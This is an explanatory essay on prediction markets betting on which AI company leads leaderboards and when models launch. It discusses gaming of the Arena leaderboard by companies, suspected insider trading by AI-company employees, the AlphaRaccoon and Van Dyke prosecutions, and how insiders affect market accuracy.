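Traders seem to give a lot of weight to whichever company leads at the time. In December 2025, a few weeks after Gemini 3 came out, they gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026. Three months later, they gave it 1%. If Anthropic kept its lead through the last week of March, as traders were nearly certain it would, the December forecast has a Brier score of 0.55, about as bad as the score for the Google forecast made just before GPT-5 came out.

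Traders in Kalshi's contract on the leader at the end of 2025 changed favorites several times. They favored OpenAI when the contract opened in November 2024. Kubinec recounts that xAI's Grok reached 35% for two weeks in March 2025, ahead of both OpenAI and Google, and that Google went above 91% after the release of Gemini 3. The odds of a Chinese model taking first place passed 40% after DeepSeek released its R1 model but had fallen to about 2% by late December.

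The Polymarket odds for the end of 2026 are weak evidence. By 29 July, people had traded only $1,400 of shares in Google's contract and $194 in OpenAI's. DeepSeek was at 2% with no trades, and placeholders such as "Company B" were at 50%, so some of these numbers aren't forecasts. Google's 12% also looks out of date, because by 13 October traders gave it a 70% chance of leading at the end of that month. Google probably has a much better chance of leading in December than the July price suggests, but an October lead can disappear by then, as the December 2025 lead did by March.

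### Whether the leader has the best AI

News reports often treat these prices as odds on who has the best AI. PredictMarketCap, for example, wrote in March that OpenAI had "just a 14% chance of having the best model by year-end".

Other measures can rank the models differently. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, and GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models on it at its release, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. GPT-5 scored 150, compared with 145 for Google DeepMind's model of June 2025. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5 solved 22% and Google's model none. Google's 80% in August 2025 was therefore a misleading guide to which model was more capable.

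Kalshi traders can bet on which company will have the highest coding average on LiveBench on 31 December 2026. LiveBench regularly changes its questions and doesn't rank models by votes. In late August, Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Google's best model was 16th. Traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance of winning, but the median forecast from a panel of eight forecasters was 35% for Anthropic and 37% for OpenAI. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies without a contract. If one of those companies wins, every Yes share expires worthless, so a trader who perfectly forecast how the listed companies compare could still lose money.

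Companies can also tune a model to please Arena's voters. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, but the model on the leaderboard was a special version "optimized for conversationality", according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Users were puzzled because the public version didn't seem that good. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, said it would add the public version to the leaderboard, and changed its policy.

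Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made a broader criticism. It found that a few companies could test many private variants on Arena, publish the best result and withdraw the rest. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company actually releases. Willison objected that a company that can try dozens of variants and release the one voters like best still has a strong incentive to game the ranking. In its longer reply, Arena said its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It saw nothing wrong with companies using votes to find their best model. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

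The researchers and Arena disagreed widely on how much private testing helps. The researchers' simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 20 variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that this number depended entirely on how much the simulation assumed scores would vary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

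Arena's figure is about right if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, and the highest of 50 would on average be about 14 points too high. A gain of 100 points from 20 variants would need a standard deviation of about 54 points, which is only possible if voters like some variants much more than others. Such a gain wouldn't disappear with more votes. Arena would call it a real improvement, while critics would say the company had selected for whatever pleases voters.

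Arena voters sometimes prefer wrong answers. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human-written training data and evaluations, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer with a made-up line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Style control might reduce the reward for impressive formatting, but it doesn't check facts, and most of the Polymarket contracts described here use rankings without it.

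Even Arena's estimate of 11 points matters to traders, because it is larger than the nine-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in August 2025. If a contract settles a few weeks after a launch, there may not yet be enough new votes to correct the score.

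## Trading by people with inside knowledge

A company that tests a model privately on Arena can see how voters rate it before traders can, and its employees often know when the model will come out. Engineers have to reserve computing capacity for a launch, and lawyers, publicists and early customers have to prepare. Hundreds of people may therefore know the date a few days ahead, while outsiders mostly have rumors.

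Before prediction markets, it was hard to make money from inside knowledge of a release date. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2025, and the exact day of a launch rarely matters much to the share price of a company as big as Google. About a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a Yes share on a release by 31 May cost 38 cents on Polymarket. Someone who knew the date could have bought then and made a 163% profit.

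Knowing a model's name can be just as valuable. Just before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a No share in Kalshi's contract on "a model called Mythos" cost about 11 cents, and it eventually paid a dollar. Anyone at Anthropic who knew the public name could have made a profit of about eight times their stake, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

The markets are also small. On Struct, the contract for Google releasing Gemini 3.0 on 17 November 2025 shows $497,000 in volume from 448 traders. One of the larger Gemini 3.0 contracts, for a release by 30 November, had $6 million in volume from 3,568 traders. An insider can take a large share of the money in a market of that size, but can't bet very much without moving the price.

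Insider trading means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner, so not every well-informed bet qualifies. The people who spotted the name "claude-fable-5" in Anthropic's systems before the launch knew more than most traders, but they were free to bet on it if they found it somewhere public and owed Anthropic no duty.

### Bets on OpenAI's products

The strongest evidence that an AI company's employee has traded on inside knowledge comes from OpenAI. In February 2026, Wired reported that the company had fired an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, had told staff in an internal message that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.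 OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets were on a launch date, how large they were, or whether they moved a price.

The same article reported that Unusual Whales, a company that sells financial data, had flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The events included the releases of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser, as well as Sam Altman's removal as chief executive in November 2023. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow an account without knowing who owns it. Unusual Whales' criteria included the account's age, its trading history and the size of the investment.

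The most striking example came in the 40 hours before the browser launch, when 13 new wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The bets averaged nearly $24,000 per wallet, so whoever placed them was probably quite confident.

But being flagged doesn't prove that a wallet belongs to an insider. One would expect new accounts, large stakes and good timing from insiders, but also from people betting just after they read a leak. The 13 wallets may belong to fewer than 13 people, since one person can open several. The figure also leaves out new wallets that bet on the wrong outcome.

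A count of winning wallets can't show what share of them belongs to insiders without a count of the losing ones. Suppose that new wallets betting heavily on a launch always win if they belong to insiders and win 30% of the time otherwise. Insiders would then own about 3% of the winning wallets if they owned 1% of all such wallets, and about 27% if they owned 10%.

One of the flagged bets has a fairly innocent explanation. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never traded from it again. The press was already reporting talks about his return when the bet was placed.

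The GPT-5.2 bets are even weaker evidence of insider trading. OpenAI released that model on 11 December 2025. The Information reported that in the preceding week a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December, and that four of them made a total of more than $13,000, an average of about $3,300 each. Traders could have made as much by following the rumors, and the article's opening, which describes the bets, includes only suspicions of insider trading.

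None of this had led to a known federal prosecution by late May 2026. Prosecutors charged a Google engineer that month in only the second known federal criminal case over prediction market trades, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). The first was against a soldier who had bet on a military operation.

### The AlphaRaccoon case

The engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, is an Italian citizen living in Switzerland. Prosecutors allege that he traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon", using confidential data from an internal Google tool. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, the account risked about $2,754,092 and made a profit of about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering,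 but no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The case involved bets on more than 20 contracts about Google's 2025 "Year in Search", an annual ranking of the people users searched for most, according to *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* (Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin, 2026). It did not involve a model launch. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, brought a parallel civil case.

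The best-known bet was that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person of the year. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that the account bought those shares at roughly 5 cents, so each one returned 20 times its price. Most of the money can't have gone on such long shots, because a profit of $1.2 million on $2.75 million is a return of 44%, equivalent to paying an average of about 70 cents for shares that all won. The account probably spent most of its money on outcomes that other traders already thought likely, for example by buying No shares on people with little chance of topping the list.

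Reports that AlphaRaccoon also won money on Gemini 3 predate the charges. Haeju Jeong, an engineer at Meta, was among the first to draw attention to the account. In a post quoted by Card Player, he wrote that it had earlier made more than $150,000 "predicting the early release of Gemini 3.0". Gizmodo reported that the account picked the exact launch day, while Dubach refers only to a "launch window". Picking the day would be much more impressive, though Gizmodo noted that the odds on the Gemini bet were far less lopsided than on some of the search bets.

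The account probably won money on Gemini 3, since anyone can check its trades on the blockchain, but a winning bet doesn't show that its owner had inside information. The $150,000 isn't part of the case that Goldstein and colleagues describe, although Google launched Gemini 3 during the period of the alleged trades. The confidential data in that case was about what people searched for, so a conviction wouldn't establish that Spagnuolo knew when Google would release a model.

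### Whether US law covers these bets

On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They argued that the bets were ordinary gambling, that the US had no authority over them, and that the internal information at issue had no commercial value to Google, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They didn't outright deny that he had made money from that information.

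The first argument depends on what counts as a swap. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits deceptive schemes in connection with swaps, and it defines swaps to include contracts whose payout depends on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Spagnuolo's lawyers say that if a bet on Google's most-searched person is a swap, so is a bet on a charity raffle or a local ping-pong match.

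The soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, made the same argument in the same Manhattan federal court. Prosecutors say he helped plan the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and spent $33,934 on related Polymarket shares, for a profit of about $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that a swap must be directly connected to an economic outcome. The judge, Margaret Garnett, asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026). Prosecutors called the contracts "inherently economic", according to *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026).

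It may be harder to show that Spagnuolo's bets were swaps. The law firm Sidley (2026) points out that Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices, while a list of popular searches seems to affect mainly Google's own revenue. The launch of a leading AI model probably falls between the two, because it can affect the company's competitors, customers and suppliers, many of which are publicly traded.

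The second argument concerns geography, because the act applies abroad only if an activity has a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce or effect on it. In September 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a British hedge fund manager who had manipulated an exchange rate from abroad to trigger an option. That case had a clear American victim, Morgan Stanley, which had to pay $20 million.

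Goldstein and colleagues think Spagnuolo's case is harder for the government. Prosecutors haven't alleged that anyone on the other side of his trades was in the US, and Polymarket's international platform bans US traders. The company has its headquarters in New York, and prosecutors say the team that decides which contracts to list works mainly there. But traders deal directly with one another, and a trial court has ruled that servers in the US aren't enough of a connection.

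The government's best argument may be that the trades harmed Google, a US company. Prosecutors say the search rankings are commercially valuable because they attract users and media coverage and impress advertisers, which is why the defense denies that they had any such value. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco who bet on a launch would find it harder to use the defense's arguments about location and commercial value, because the employee would be trading from the US and a launch plan is plainly worth something to the company.

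By early December 2026, news outlets had not reported a ruling on Spagnuolo's motion. Van Dyke failed to get his case dismissed, and jury selection began on 7 December. *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (ABC News, 2026) calls it the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court left the question of whether his contracts were swaps for the trial. Another judge in the same court wouldn't have to follow that decision. A financial regulation expert told Wired that the swaps question would probably reach the Supreme Court.

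### Platform rules and company policies

Employees who bet on launches can get into trouble even if the defendants win the dispute over the definition of a swap. Wire fraud is a separate charge that doesn't depend on that definition, although Van Dyke's lawyers have challenged it, arguing that nobody was defrauded. Garnett also noted at the October hearing that all Polymarket users must agree not to bet on inside information. After Van Dyke's arrest, Polymarket increased its monitoring of suspicious trades.

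Kalshi bans insider trading too, and has punished people for it. In February 2026 it announced that a user with "near-perfect" success on about $4,000 of trades related to MrBeast, a YouTube video maker, was an employee of MrBeast's company. Kalshi suspended the user for two years and fined them $20,000, and the company then fired them, as Fortune (2026) reported. Kalshi could punish the user because it knew who they were, whereas a blockchain record alone shows only a wallet.

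OpenAI's policy bans employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Prosecutors say Spagnuolo certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies. Google put him on leave after he was charged. Many companies have long banned employees from trading shares on confidential information, and The Information reported in December 2025 that more of them were making sure these policies covered prediction markets.

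A ban on betting with confidential information is hard to enforce against someone who says they were guessing, and it may not cover a friend who heard the release date in conversation. A ban on employees betting on their own company would be easier to enforce, because the employer would only have to show that the employee placed the bet.

### Whether insiders make prices more accurate

Some people think the purpose of prediction markets is to attract well-informed bets. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, said in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. If an employee knows that a launch is coming tomorrow and buys Yes until the price reaches 95 cents, anyone who sees the price gets a better forecast. On this view, banning insiders makes forecasts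 worse because it excludes the people who know most.

The objection to insider trading is that the insider's profit comes from other traders' losses. If the allegations against Spagnuolo are true, his $1.2 million came from people who didn't know that he had already seen the answers. Van Dyke's lawyers asked who he could pay restitution to, since nobody could identify the victims. But traders still lose money even when they can't be identified, and the insider's employer loses control of its information.

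The costs can also drive other traders away. Suppose a market maker, who constantly offers to buy and sell shares, thinks a launch has a 50% chance. One trader in ten is an insider who knows the outcome, and the others buy Yes or No at random. If the launch is going to happen, the 10% who are insiders and half of the other 90% buy Yes, for a total of 55%. If it isn't, only 45% buy Yes. A purchase of Yes therefore raises the market maker's estimate from 50% to 55%, and a purchase of No lowers it to 45%.

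To break even, the market maker has to sell Yes at 55 cents and buy it at 45. The insiders' trades make the price more informative, and ordinary traders pay for this through the ten-cent gap. If half of the traders were insiders, the market maker would have to sell at 75 cents and buy at 25. Few ordinary traders would want to bet at those prices, and once they left, the insiders would have nobody to win money from.

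Insiders also have a reason to trade in small amounts and keep quiet about what they know, because they make more money if they buy before the price rises. An employee who has bet on a release date may even try to speed up or delay the launch, which would be a worse problem for an AI company than a leaked date.

There doesn't seem to be good evidence on how these effects balance out for AI launches. Fan and colleagues found that in markets on geopolitical events, following accounts with a record of good timing didn't improve on current prices. Those accounts weren't necessarily insiders, and the price may already have reflected their trades. The case for allowing insider trading on launch dates looks weak, because the public gains little from learning a release date a day or two early and other traders lose money.

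### The effect on accuracy records

Insider trading can make a market look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a contract trades at 40% for 97 days, then at 95% for the last three because insiders buy, and the launch happens on time. The final price has a Brier score of 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. The average score over all 100 days is 0.349, compared with 0.36 if the price had stayed at 40%. Someone who needed a forecast two months ahead would have seen 40% with or without the insiders.

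Prices in the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 markets both rose late, as they would if insiders were buying. But there was so much public news about GPT-5 by then that its price would have risen without any illegal trades. A price graph alone doesn't show whether the buyers were insiders or people who had read the news. Insider trading also complicates comparisons between platforms, because employees have more reason to bet on Polymarket than to submit a forecast on Metaculus. If Polymarket's final prices are more accurate, the reason may be insider trading rather than money making ordinary forecasters more careful.

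Even insiders may not know much about a release date months ahead. Plans change, and Business Insider's sources were off by about a year on GPT-5's release. Betting early also ties up money for a long time on a date that could slip.

Insiders seem to have had little effect on some prices. Polymarket's June contract on Claude Mythos was still at 11% on 14 May 2026, less than four weeks before the launch. Anyone who knew the plan could have multiplied their money by nine, and a few determined buyers would have pushed the price much higher. Either the date wasn't settled yet, or the people who knew it didn't bet much.
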